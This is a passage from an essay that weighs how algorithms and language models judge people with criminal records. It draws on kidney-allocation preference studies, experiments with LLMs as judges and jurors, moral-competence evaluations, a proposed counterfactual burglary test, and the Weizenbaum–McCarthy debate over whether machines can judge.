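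The two choices that everyone faced came from an earlier study by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), in which the same people made the same kidney choices in different sessions. Many people changed their answers to these two between sessions, and answers were less stable when people found a choice difficult. A system that learns from one session may therefore learn answers that the person would not give in another.

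*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes asking people repeatedly over time, so that their answers are more likely to reflect deeply held views. It mentions criminal records as a feature that some people would count and others would strongly reject. Repetition helps if someone's answers change because she is distracted or tired, but it helps less if they change because she is learning. Suppose that in March she penalises Hugo for his robbery, but after thinking about it she no longer does so in June. Averaging her answers gives him half the penalty, which was never her view. It would be better to use her June answer, but only if she changed her mind for a reason and not because of something she had watched the night before, and somebody has to ask her to find out which it was.

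### What "two serious crimes" leaves out

A count of serious crimes is only slightly more informative than the label "criminal". It omits what the patient did, when, how old he was, and why. It also depends on what the person filling in the form considers serious, so the woman who broke into an empty house at twenty-two might have one serious crime or none. If she has one, she gets the same penalty as a man who committed murder last year, and a smaller one than somebody convicted of two burglaries as a teenager.

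A count also leaves out the rare case in which a crime might matter. If a man stabs his neighbour in the kidneys and both men then need a transplant, many people would put the neighbour first, for the same reason that it seemed unfair to kill a passer-by to save the man who cut the car's brakes.

To describe a single offence properly, designers might use five types of offence, four periods for how long ago it happened, two age groups for the offender, and three degrees of culpability. This gives 5 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 120 different offences and 7,140 possible pairs of offences. If the features simply add up, the model has only ten weights to estimate, so nobody needs to see every pair. But the features almost certainly interact. Time probably matters more for a theft than for a murder, and youth may excuse a fight more than a planned fraud. Allowing each pair of features to interact raises the number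 of weights to 45.

One existing data set on kidney choices has 40 answers from each person, which is fewer than the number of weights in this model. Researchers could combine many people's answers, but they would lose the individual differences Keswani and colleagues found. They could ask each person several hundred questions, but the answers would get worse as people got tired. All of this assumes that each patient has committed only one offence.

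A hospital would also need the facts, which criminal records often omit or misstate. Someone would have to investigate the pasts of seriously ill people, and those patients would need a way to challenge the findings before the kidney went to somebody else. The mistakes in Mikhail Arroyo's case took more than a year to sort out, and a patient on dialysis may not live that long.

It is easier to have an LLM read a description in words, but the LLM then has to supply the weights.

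### The same choices put to language models

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), first posted in 2025 and since revised, compared LLMs with people on kidney choices. It tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The human answers came from participants in earlier studies, including the 289 people in Freedman and colleagues' survey, 150 from the study of unstable preferences, and 132 who each made 40 choices.

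The 150 people had chosen between patients described by their serious crimes, child dependents, alcohol use and years of life to be gained. Some of these choices were one-sided. For example, one patient might have committed two serious crimes, drunk heavily and stand to gain ten years, while the other had committed none, didn't drink and would gain thirty. People typically agreed more than 90 per cent of the time in such cases, and the models made the same choices. We can learn little from these cases about how people or models weigh crimes, because all the factors favoured the same patient.

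The models and people chose differently when the features conflicted. Dickerson and colleagues report that models often did not trade off the number of serious crimes against considerations such as child dependents or drinking, even where people were willing to. The models also gave more weight than people did to years gained and working hours, and less to waiting time and obesity. The published comparison averages the models, so it doesn't show how many children would have offset a given number of crimes for any particular model.

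If a model never trades criminal record against other factors, no finite exchange rate describes its choice. When it always puts the patient with fewer crimes first, Ines gets the kidney even if Hugo has five children and would live forty years longer. Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the way a dictionary puts every word beginning with A before every word beginning with B, whatever the later letters. The same study found lexical priority in a separate test that didn't involve crimes, where both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of health or drinking.

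Always ranking patients with a clean record above those with a criminal record seems hard to defend. A single crime from thirty years ago would outweigh any number of children, and a patient could do nothing to make up for it. But refusing to trade off criminal records against other factors isn't always a mistake. A doctor who ignores criminal records also refuses, since no number of crimes would make her move a patient down the list. So although people made these trade-offs and the models didn't, that difference doesn't settle which of them was right.

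The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones, which may not put a clean record first. The kidney test would be easy to repeat, and more useful if the researchers also described the crimes.

### Machines that rarely hesitate

Answers varied much more from person to person than they did when a model was asked the same question repeatedly. In 14 choices involving age, drinking and dependents, 17.3 per cent of the human answers went against the majority. Dickerson and colleagues asked each model the same questions 60 times, and between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent of its answers differed from its usual choice.

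Dickerson and colleagues defend comparing many people with one model. They argue that a hospital would use the same system repeatedly, so its answers would replace the varied judgments of human decision-makers. Patients may prefer this, since their chances wouldn't depend on who is on duty. But a minority view would lose all influence, as it did when the car averaged its voters' weights.

The models' answers were also less firm than these figures suggest. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preference in 36 per cent of the choices when the researchers swapped the order of the two patients' descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its preference in 43 per cent when they changed the order of the questions. A model can therefore give the same answer sixty times and still base it on something irrelevant, such as which patient is described first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not change any of its preferences in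 either test, so not all LLMs have this fault.

Dickerson and colleagues then let the models flip a coin instead of choosing. People used this option across most of the choices, but the models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though still much less often than people. When the researchers replaced the coin flip with other answers, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information", the models rarely chose those either.

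When a patient is described as having committed "two serious crimes", asking for more information is surely the best response. The hesitation tests didn't include crimes, so we don't know whether the models would have responded this way. Deciding immediately requires an assumption about the crimes, and readers can't tell from the answer what that assumption was.

Hesitation can also do harm, because a kidney that isn't transplanted in time becomes unusable and helps neither patient. But a system can report a near tie without stopping the process if the hospital has agreed in advance to hold a lottery or ask a committee. A lottery also treats Hugo and Ines as equals, unlike a confident choice based on a vague crime count.

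### Training a model to choose as people do

Dickerson and colleagues tried to correct the models by fine-tuning them, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They trained four open models on 30 choices from each of the 132 people (3,960 in all) and tested them on each person's remaining ten. Qwen-3-14B did best, with its accuracy in predicting people's choices rising from 58 to 77 per cent. With a coin flip as a third option, its accuracy rose from 45 to 66 per cent.

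Fine-tuning also made the models flip a coin more often, at roughly the rate people do, but often in the wrong cases. More than 60 per cent of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip a coin in more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had.

A decision tree, a simple model made up of yes-or-no questions about the patients, scored 78 per cent on the two-way choices, as high as the best LLM. A hospital could print the tree on a page for patients to read. There is little reason to use an LLM for choices with three numerical features. The opacity of an LLM would be justified only if it could handle information the table leaves out, such as a paragraph about how a robbery happened, and this experiment didn't test that.

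The training data contained no crimes either. A similar experiment with crimes might well produce a model that makes the same trade-offs between crimes and children as people do. But the model would be copying a view about convicted people, which wouldn't settle whether hospitals should follow that view.

### Does the majority have authority here?

American transplant policy doesn't count a patient's crimes, though some people would. The UNOS ethics committee would consider even prisoners for a transplant. The Supreme Court held in *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976) that deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious medical needs violates the Constitution, though this doesn't entitle a prisoner to any particular kidney. Someone who finished a sentence years ago has an even clearer claim to be treated like other patients.

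A criminal past can still affect a patient's chances before they reach the waiting list. During the evaluation, a doctor who dislikes what the patient did can easily exaggerate a legitimate concern, such as whether the patient will get to appointments. Keeping crimes out of the matching software wouldn't prevent this.

There are good reasons to listen to the public anyway. Someone has to decide how much waiting time counts against years of life gained, and medical training gives no special insight into how much a patient's children should matter. Freedman and colleagues point out that committees often set the weights in existing exchanges in an opaque and ad hoc way. A survey can at least be inspected. The public also supplies the organs. If many people refused to donate because a murderer might receive their kidney, fewer patients would get a transplant, including patients who had never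 committed a crime. That could be the kind of "societal imperative" the UNOS committee allowed for, but angry survey answers wouldn't be enough to establish it without evidence that people actually refuse to donate.

The case against using surveys to set priority for kidneys is stronger for crimes than for waiting time or age. A judge who sentences a robber must hear his side, stay within the law and give reasons, and the robber can appeal. If survey results are then used to move him down the kidney list, he may die because of a penalty that no court imposed and nobody had to justify to him. The people who voted for that penalty also risk very little, since most don't expect to be convicted of a serious crime, whereas almost any of them could one day lose priority because of waiting time or age.

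Freedman and colleagues deliberately left race out, and most participants in their first survey didn't consider it an acceptable basis for priority. But counting a patient's past crimes would let race affect priority if police and courts have treated one racial group more harshly, making its conviction rate higher. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants feared such unequal treatment. People who reject racial priority could then vote for a rule that partly depends on race without noticing.

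The sensible approach is to settle first that a past crime gives no one a weaker claim to treatment, and then to ask the public how to balance the remaining considerations, such as waiting time and years gained. A supporter of majority weights might object that the public should decide whether past crimes count too, since ethicists and committees have no better claim to rule on who deserves what. I don't think that follows, because we let majorities set the length of prison sentences through their legislatures without letting them vote on whether a particular class of people may see a doctor.

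Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of people discuss a question and try to agree on a policy. An assembly on kidneys could include patients, donors and people with convictions, and its members would have to give one another reasons. Some of them would probably change their minds, as four people did in a single interview. An assembly might still vote to count violent crimes, but it would have to say which ones, for how long and why. A patient could then dispute those reasons, which he couldn't do if he were given only a weight of −0.8.

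## Language models tested as judges and moral advisers

Mikhail Arroyo's mother could have explained in a few sentences what CrimSAFE's grid left out about her son. A landlord today could paste those sentences into an LLM without anyone having to decide beforehand whether to add a column for severe disabilities. The landlord could also describe the type of crime, how serious it was, how long ago it happened and the circumstances behind it without using fixed categories.

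An LLM has to find the relevant facts and give each a sensible weight, whereas the designers of earlier systems made these choices in advance. Researchers have tested both abilities, though mostly on cases that have little to do with criminal records.

### A war-crimes appeal in four versions

The best-known test of an LLM as a judge repeats an earlier experiment on human judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. They adapted a real war-crimes case from the former Yugoslavia and wrote briefs that focused on one easily understood point of law. They independently varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent and whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically, though his character had no legal bearing on the appeal.

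Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions. The table shows how two imaginary judges would decide them, one who follows only precedent and one who follows only sympathy.

| Defendant | Precedent | Follows precedent | Follows sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Supports the conviction | Uphold | Overturn |
| Sympathetic | Against the conviction | Overturn | Overturn |
| Unsympathetic | Supports the conviction | Uphold | Uphold |
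| Unsympathetic | Against the conviction | Overturn | Uphold |

Law professors predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more to judges than the defendant's character. But the precedent had no detectable effect on the 31 real judges, who tended to follow their sympathies instead. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared these judges with 91 students from elite American law schools and found that the students followed the precedent rather than their sympathies.

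Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. Like the students, it was strongly influenced by precedent but not by sympathy. According to *Study*, Tech.co's news report on the experiment, GPT-4o followed the law over 90 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the students.

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another attempt told it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the LLM Claude drafted and they lightly edited, reports that GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist judge, meaning one who applies the legal rules and disregards everything else.

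### Is a formalist a worse judge?

Posner and Saran think the result counts against GPT-4o. Their reasoning, as quoted by the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton and the law professor Nancy Rapoport in a conversation published in August 2025 about the experiment, is that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, so it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students make better judges than professionals do.

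This conclusion is hasty. Experienced drivers may check their mirrors less often than learners, but that isn't why they drive better. Similarly, federal judges surely know more than students about evidence, procedure and people, but they may still be too easily moved by a likeable defendant.

Posner and Saran's better argument is that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. The precedent in the experiment was weak, so a judge who ignored it wasn't necessarily defying the law. But it is hard to see why a conviction for war crimes should depend on how likeable the convicted man is.

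If the law compels a result she dislikes, Norton says she will hold her nose "and do it", but she may add a footnote saying she dislikes the result and urge the higher court to reconsider. A count of votes to uphold or overturn the conviction would put her among the formalists, even though she had noticed the rule's flaws.

A more basic limit for criminal records is that the experiment used an appeal about a point of law, so GPT-4o was right to treat the defendant's character as irrelevant. At sentencing, the same answer would be a serious error, because federal law requires the judge to consider the defendant's history and character. The experiment did not test whether GPT-4o would notice this difference, and it did not vary the defendant's crime or earlier record.

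The human results are also uncertain, because only seven or eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions. An experiment that small could easily miss a moderate effect of precedent. Researchers can have GPT-4o decide the case many times, but repeated answers about one appeal don't show how it would decide others.

### Follow-ups with other models and cases

Posner described further experiments in a public lecture in April 2026. One concerned choice of law, or which state's or country's law applies to a dispute. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. Posner also mentioned surveys in which a majority of federal judges said they used AI tools in some way.

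Other researchers have found models that do respond to sympathy. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had LLMs play jurors with their own backgrounds and political views, and measured what made them treat a defendant less severely. Expressions of remorse reduced severity in a sizable minority of the models, including DeepSeek-V4 and Gemini, and made no difference in half. Emotional appeals reduced severity in a modest majority but increased it in some, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Some simulated jurors were also more lenient toward defendants whose lives resembled their own. One played by GPT-5 mini cited her compassion "as a mother" for a defendant who had feared for her baby.

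These results don't contradict Posner and Saran's, because GPT-4o had to settle a legal question, while the simulated jurors had to act out a personality and choose a severity. But the results do count against the claim in Posner and Saran's summary that formalism is deeply embedded in GPT-4o's architecture. A few failed prompts on one case can't establish that, and closely related models behave differently when the role changes. An LLM may therefore give an old burglary a different weight when a landlord asks it to be "a strict property manager" than when the landlord asks for "fair-minded advice".

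Strict formalism would also mean ignoring a rule's purpose. Suppose a block of flats bars anyone with a burglary conviction from holding the master keys, to protect the residents' belongings. A cleaner with such a conviction grabs the keys to let firefighters in. She breaks the rule as worded without defeating its purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) tested LLMs on conflicts between text and purpose in five experiments and found that at least some respond to both, much as people do, even in newly written cases.

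Models also have biases. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested for the halo effect, in which someone's prestige improves people's opinion of their unrelated qualities, and the virtuous victim effect, in which people think better of someone's character because that person was wronged. The LLMs showed a smaller halo effect than humans but a larger virtuous victim effect. A model that rates victims' character too highly may also judge the people who harmed them too harshly, although the experiment was not designed to measure that.

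*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) is more favourable to the machines. It compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study infers from this that the models' sentences are also closer to any plausible correct sentence.

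A model can be closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges typically are, yet further from the right sentence. Suppose five judges give 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years and a model gives 7. The judges' average is 6, so the model is 1 year away from it, while the judges are 2.4 years away on average. But if the right sentence is 3 years, the model is wrong by 4 years and the judges by only 3.4 on average. The experiment does show that a model could usefully reduce the differences between judges, but so could the average of past sentences in the Malaysian software.

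### Finding what matters in a longer story

In all these experiments, someone had already chosen the facts. Kilov and colleagues, whose complaint about such tests appeared earlier, ran two experiments to find out what happens when a model has to choose them itself. They divided moral competence into five tasks:

- identify the morally relevant features of a situation;
- judge how important each one is;
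- give reasons why they matter;
- combine the reasons into an overall judgement;
- notice what further information is needed.

The first experiment used twelve short cases from published research. Six LLMs and a group of ordinary people answered the same questions about each case. Then 590 other people, who weren't told which answers came from a machine, compared the answers in pairs and chose the one that did each task better. The second experiment repeated this with twelve new cases and 586 raters, and added answers from professional philosophers. The researchers took the new cases from an unpublished collection, so they couldn't have been in the models' training data. They removed morally loaded words from the cases and left the relevant facts among irrelevant details.

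Kilov and colleagues score each model relative to ordinary people, who are set at zero. The formula that turned kidney patients' utilities into probabilities also converts these scores into the chance that raters prefer a model's answer to a human one. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for finding relevant features in the published cases, which means raters preferred its answer about 58 per cent of the time. The table gives the converted figures for the first two tasks, with a dash where the model did not differ significantly from people.

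| Model | Finding features, published cases | Finding features, new cases | Weighing them, published cases | Weighing them, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – | 57% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – | 56% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% | 54% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% | – | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – | – | – |

In the new cases, the models no longer did better than people overall, and three of them did worse at finding what mattered. They did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion. Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than people at noticing missing information, though it had trouble with the information it was given. These results fit the idea that LLMs reason well enough about a fact once somebody has pointed it out. The low scores for weighing facts may be partly due to the low scores for finding them, since a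 model can't correctly weigh a fact it has missed.

The drop is real but not enormous, since even the weakest model won about four comparisons in ten. The human answers also had an advantage, because the researchers picked the best of several for each case. The raters judged which answer seemed better, so style may have influenced them. The philosophers did no better than anyone else, which could mean that training in ethics doesn't help with everyday problems or that the raters couldn't recognise when it did. All six models are now old, and newer ones may be better at this, but few of the tests that could show it involve cases as untidy as these.

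Kilov and colleagues describe how writers highlight the relevant facts without meaning to. They leave out clutter, choose verbs like "steal", end with a dilemma, and rely on the reader to assume that anything they mention must matter. A landlord does all of this when he types "The applicant has a burglary conviction from twelve years ago. Should I rent to her?" By mentioning the conviction, he implies that it is important. A fairer test would be to give an LLM her whole application, with "2014, burglary, six months" between her car registration and a letter about her cat.

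### Experiments that vary the offence or the record

Few published experiments vary a person's criminal record and measure how an LLM's response changes. Most fairness tests instead vary details that should make no difference. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applications each, in which the candidates' names suggested different races or genders. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested whether models' judicial decisions depend on factors outside the law, such as the defendant's ethnicity or the judge's age.

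Such tests are easy to score because the correct result is no change. The effect of a criminal record is harder to score, because a record should change some decisions and not others, and people dispute by how much. Even so, the hiring study gives a reason not to rely on old results, since it found that the direction of the bias had reversed between generations of models.

The nearest thing to a test of past offences is *FairFund-Bench* (2026), which asks LLMs to distribute money among people who need help. In one example, someone whose car has been essential for getting to work asks for help with the rent. Only one paragraph changes between the five versions:

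| Version | Why the writer lost the car |
|---|---|
| No cause | No explanation |
| Bad luck | A car accident |
| Own fault | Neglected engine trouble |
| Offence | A car accident and a charge for driving under the influence |
| Offence and redemption | The same, with signs of having reformed |

The second and fourth versions describe the same damage and need, so comparing them shows how much the offence reduces what a model gives the writer. Comparing the last two shows whether that reduction is smaller for a writer who has reformed, which Louisiana's TIGER score couldn't take into account. But the offence here also helped to cause the hardship, so a model that gives the drunk driver less may do so because he brought the trouble on himself, and not because it counts past offences against people in general. Using an unrelated burglary from twelve years ago instead would separate these two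 explanations.

*LLMs as Simulated Jurors* repeats a mock-jury experiment about sexual assault that varied the number of allegations against the defendant and the years that had passed before anyone reported the crime. Both resemble parts of a criminal record, but they bear on whether the defendant is guilty, not on how much a proven offence should count against someone decades later. Several independent allegations may be evidence of guilt, and a long delay may make jurors doubt the accuser's memory.

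The kidney experiments varied the number of serious crimes and found that models often did not trade it off against anything else. None of these studies separately varied the type, date and legal outcome of a single offence.

One study shows a model giving a criminal record too much weight. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) asked GPT-4o mini which of two defendants was more likely to reoffend. Its answers followed past arrests and convictions more closely than any other information. This was reasonable, because earlier research has linked a person's record to reoffending. But the record did not predict reoffending among these defendants, and the model's answers added nothing useful to the other data.

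### Moral competence and its imitation

Suppose an LLM advises the landlord to accept the woman because her burglary was long ago and she has changed. This is good advice, but the model may have reached it by copying what people tend to write about old convictions. It might give the same advice if the burglary had happened last month.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model can do well in a test by imitating moral reasoning and then fail when a case differs from the ones it has effectively memorised, which the paper calls the facsimile problem. UAB, a co-author's university, gives organ allocation as an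 example of a decision for which people would need to know about a model's competence before relying on it.

Why an LLM gave good answers in testing matters even to a landlord who only cares about good decisions, because the landlord can't test it on every applicant it will assess. Those answers give reason to expect good answers about the next applicant if the LLM was responding to the age and severity of offences, but not if it had a forgiving tone that happened to suit most of the test cases.

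Another difficulty is what Haas and colleagues call moral multidimensionality. Moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, and a competent judge must also set aside irrelevant ones. A model may treat the date of an offence correctly in a simple example but overlook it when the file also mentions a disability, a dependent child and an unpaid bill.

The standard a model should meet is less clear. Kilov and colleagues compared models with people, but people disagree about old convictions and may be wrong. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes examining the structure of a model's judgements rather than using human answers as the baseline. This avoids choosing whom to imitate, but a model could be consistent and still unjust if, for example, it counted every burglary against every applicant for life.

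### A test with one burglary

A practical test can combine these ideas, using the flat application from the woman who burgled an empty house twelve years ago. In this version, she served six months for it and now has a steady job and a good reference. The researchers write a hundred differently worded versions of her file, with the conviction among many other details. They ask the LLM whether the landlord should accept her, ask for more information or refuse.

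They then change one fact at a time and write down the expected result before running anything, because it would otherwise be too easy to invent a justification for whatever the model did. The figures below are invented and show how many times out of 100 each of two models recommends accepting her.

| Change | Expected result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70 | 70 |
| The conviction was twelve months ago | Lower | 68 | 35 |
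| The court dismissed the charge | Higher | 71 | 92 |
| The owners were asleep upstairs and she had a knife | No higher | 45 | 52 |
| She has a different surname | Same | 70 | 69 |
| The conviction comes first in the file | Same | 52 | 71 |

With a hundred answers to each version, a difference of less than about 13 points could easily be due to chance. The models give identical advice about the original application, so an ordinary test would not distinguish them. But Model A's advice depends on the knife and on where the conviction appears in the file, and hardly at all on the date or whether the court convicted her. Model B's advice depends on the facts a careful landlord would want considered.

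The researchers should test only predictions that people with different views of punishment could accept. Nearly everyone agrees that a dismissed charge should count for less than a conviction. But people disagree about whether a burglary should count half as much after five years or after ten, so the researchers shouldn't lower a model's score for using either period. They can report which one it uses and let a landlord or legislature decide whether that is acceptable.

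Two further versions would test abilities that changing a single detail does not. In one, the file lists "arrested for burglary, 2014" but not how the case ended, and the model is expected to ask for the outcome instead of making a recommendation. In the other, the researchers keep the file the same but change the decision, comparing the woman with an otherwise identical applicant who has no conviction for a flat, a kidney and a job mentoring people leaving prison. The conviction should count slightly against her for the flat and not at all for the kidney, and it may help her get the job. A model that applies the same penalty in all three cases fails to account for how the conviction's relevance depends on the decision, even if its answer about the flat is reasonable.

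Even a perfect result would only cover cases like these. The researchers could make memorisation less likely by keeping the files private and adding unusual details, such as that the burglar broke in to rescue a dog. A model that had only learned to treat burglaries from twelve years ago leniently would probably get some of the unusual cases wrong.

### Do the stated reasons explain the answer?

An LLM will explain its recommendation if the landlord asks, but the explanation can be a plausible justification that had nothing to do with the recommendation. The model produces it in the same way as any other text, by generating words that fit what came before. In his lecture, Posner listed LLMs' explanations as one of the obstacles to replacing judges, because "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions".

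Human judges have a similar problem. The Connecticut judge who sentenced the same babysitter twice gave different reasons each time and didn't remember the first set. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner also spoke of a gap between how judges publicly justify their decisions and how they actually reach them. LLMs learn from published opinions, which contain the official justifications, so they may become very good at producing such justifications regardless of what drives their answers.

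The burglary test offers a way to check. If the model says that it recommended the woman because her offence was twelve years ago, the researchers can change the date to last year and see whether the recommendation changes. If it doesn't, the stated reason looks false. But this can be misleading when she has two good reasons in her favour and either would have been enough:

| Burglary | Reference | Recommendation |
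|---|---|---|
| Twelve years ago | Excellent | Accept |
| Last year | Excellent | Accept |
| Twelve years ago | None | Accept |
| Last year | None | Refuse |

Changing only the date makes no difference here, but the last two rows show that the date does matter. A fair check therefore has to remove the reasons both separately and together.

The check should also look for facts that affect the answer but don't appear in the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed many of its kidney choices because the patients appeared in a different order, so an explanation of those choices that mentioned only the patients' health and families would have been incomplete. A landlord's LLM might likewise cite the woman's short time in her job when the burglary changed its answer.

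A model's stated reasons sometimes match its behaviour. GPT-4o mini's one-sentence explanations emphasised the defendants' past arrests and convictions, and its predictions did follow them. To that extent the explanations were true, but that didn't make the predictions accurate, because the record was a poor guide to who would reoffend. An explanation can at most reveal a model's real reasons so that people can criticise them.

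A false explanation can be worse for an applicant than none. If the refusal letter cites her short time in the job, she may wait another year before applying again, and the burglary will still count against her. A landlord could avoid this by running her application through the model again without the conviction before refusing her. If she would then have been accepted, the letter should name the conviction, whatever explanation the model gave. He would need to run both versions several times because the answer may vary by chance, but that takes a few minutes and gives her something she can dispute.

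## The claim that only humans can judge

Some people would object to a machine judge even if it passed every test. The best-known statement of this view comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. In 1966 he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed that people took it seriously. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that people should never give computers certain tasks, including judging.

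In the book, Weizenbaum says that John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". In his review of the book, McCarthy stood by the question, provided that "tell" means "eventually tell" and that the knowledge is something one person can reliably teach another.

The qualification about teaching makes McCarthy's claim much more modest. An experienced judge can teach a new one which injuries count as serious, but perhaps not what she has learned from twenty years of watching frightened people lie. McCarthy could reply that if she can't reliably teach this, we should wonder whether it is knowledge, since a prejudice is also hard to put into words and feels just as certain.

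Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and may sometimes reach "correct" ones, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*). He concluded that since nobody knows how to make computers wise, nobody should give them tasks that demand wisdom. Just Tech's summary of his book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, explains that he distinguished deciding, which a programmer can reduce to calculation, from choosing, which requires judgement.

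People who say that only humans can judge may mean any of three things:

- machines can't reach the right verdicts;
- machines can reach the right verdicts, but not for the right reasons;
- machines could do both, but lack the standing to judge a person.

A good enough record of verdicts would refute the first of these claims and leave the others untouched.

### Can a machine reach the right verdict?

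Weizenbaum and McCarthy argued about Weizenbaum's book in the spring of 1976. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum said he saw no limit to how intelligent a computer could become, but he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs because a computer learns about the world differently from a person who has grown up among other people. *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), which an MIT researcher sent to McCarthy as comments, raised the related issue of the culture that a judge or psychiatrist shares with the person in front of them. A machine that can store the value of stolen jewellery still has no experience of living in a house after a burglary.

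McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, answered that people who are both deaf and blind miss most ordinary experience and still develop a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. This shows that understanding can survive the loss of a great deal of experience, but not that it can survive the loss of all experience, because deaf-blind people still have bodies, families and fears. Judges have smaller gaps in their experience. Most have never been addicted to heroin or shared a cell, and courts expect them to learn about such things from testimony and reading. An LLM has trained on more accounts of addiction than any judge could read in a lifetime, and examining its verdicts is the way to find out whether that is enough.

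Another argument is that no machine could reach the right verdicts, because judges don't follow rules that anyone could program. Mind Matters (2023), a website about natural and artificial intelligence, quotes two American judges. Benjamin Cardozo found it comic that his colleagues made decisions "by a formula they cannot state", and Jerome Frank called what guides a judge "wordless knowledge". Mind Matters concludes that a system like ChatGPT can't learn to judge from published opinions, because they leave out how the judges really decided.

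The philosopher John McDowell gave a general version of this argument in his 1979 essay *Virtue and Reason*. He thought no set of rules could capture a mature moral outlook, because however carefully someone wrote the rules, applying them mechanically would eventually give a result she could see was wrong. He thought a kind person recognises what a situation calls for without deducing it from a principle.

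McDowell argued that people can be consistent without following a rule, even an unstated one. He used an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1,000, but then continues with 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is doing the same as before. The pupil could misunderstand any further rule the teacher offered, just as he misunderstood the first. Even in arithmetic, people agree partly because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way, and McDowell thought moral judgement works like this too.

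Holism of reasons makes the difficulty easier to see. Lena and Mark each burgled an empty house at twenty-two. Lena's conviction counts against her when she applies to a locksmith, while Mark's helps him with a charity that wants a mentor for people leaving prison, who may trust someone who has been through the same thing. Jonathan Dancy, the philosopher best known for defending holism, also pointed out that some facts only affect whether other facts count. The charity's purpose doesn't by itself favour Mark over anyone else, but it allows his conviction to count for him, which makes it what Dancy called an enabler.

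But holism alone doesn't rule out a formula. A programmer could write:

effect of the conviction = −2 + 5 × (1 if the job is mentoring former prisoners, otherwise 0)

This gives −2 for Lena and +3 for Mark. The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have similarly argued that a general principle can specify when a fact counts for a conclusion and when it counts against it.

Anyone who says no formula could work has to claim that there is always another condition to add. Suppose the house Mark burgled was a hostel for former prisoners. His conviction now counts against him, so the formula needs another term. If the residents have since forgiven him and written to the charity to recommend him, the programmer can add a term for that too, but only after somebody has noticed that it matters.

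One could also say that the conviction only points to the real reasons. Mark's advantage is that he knows what leaving prison is like, and the locksmith's worry is that Lena might steal. These facts may count the same way from case to case much more often than a conviction does. If so, a designer should try to record them, although they are much harder to find in a database.

In *Iudicium ex Machinae*, a defence of automated sentencing, Thomsen (2020) considers the objection that every case is unique. He agrees that every case has infinitely many features, including the victim's favourite breakfast cereal, but says that only a few are relevant and a theory of just sentencing tells us which. McDowell would doubt that such a theory could be complete. Thomsen's more practical suggestion is to let a human judge decide whether there are mitigating circumstances and enter the answer, which then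 plays a fixed role in the software. This could work well, but the judge would be doing the part that McDowell thinks no one can codify, so it wouldn't show that a machine could do it.

The best reply is that machines no longer need a written rule. Nobody gives an LLM a formula for when a conviction helps an applicant. It learns from an enormous number of examples and may treat Lena and Mark differently without any code about charities. If people can be consistent without a rule they could state, as McDowell believed, then the lack of such a rule can't be what stops a machine. A trained network is arguably a formula, because the computer calculates every answer from billions of numbers, but in that sense a human brain may follow a formula too. McDowell was denying that anyone could state the principles and then apply them without further judgement, and the builders of an LLM don't claim to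 have stated any.

This also weakens Mind Matters' objection. A network can learn from the facts and outcomes of cases even if judges describe their reasoning badly. But the judge who wrote the opinion also chose which facts to include, and probably chose those that supported her decision.

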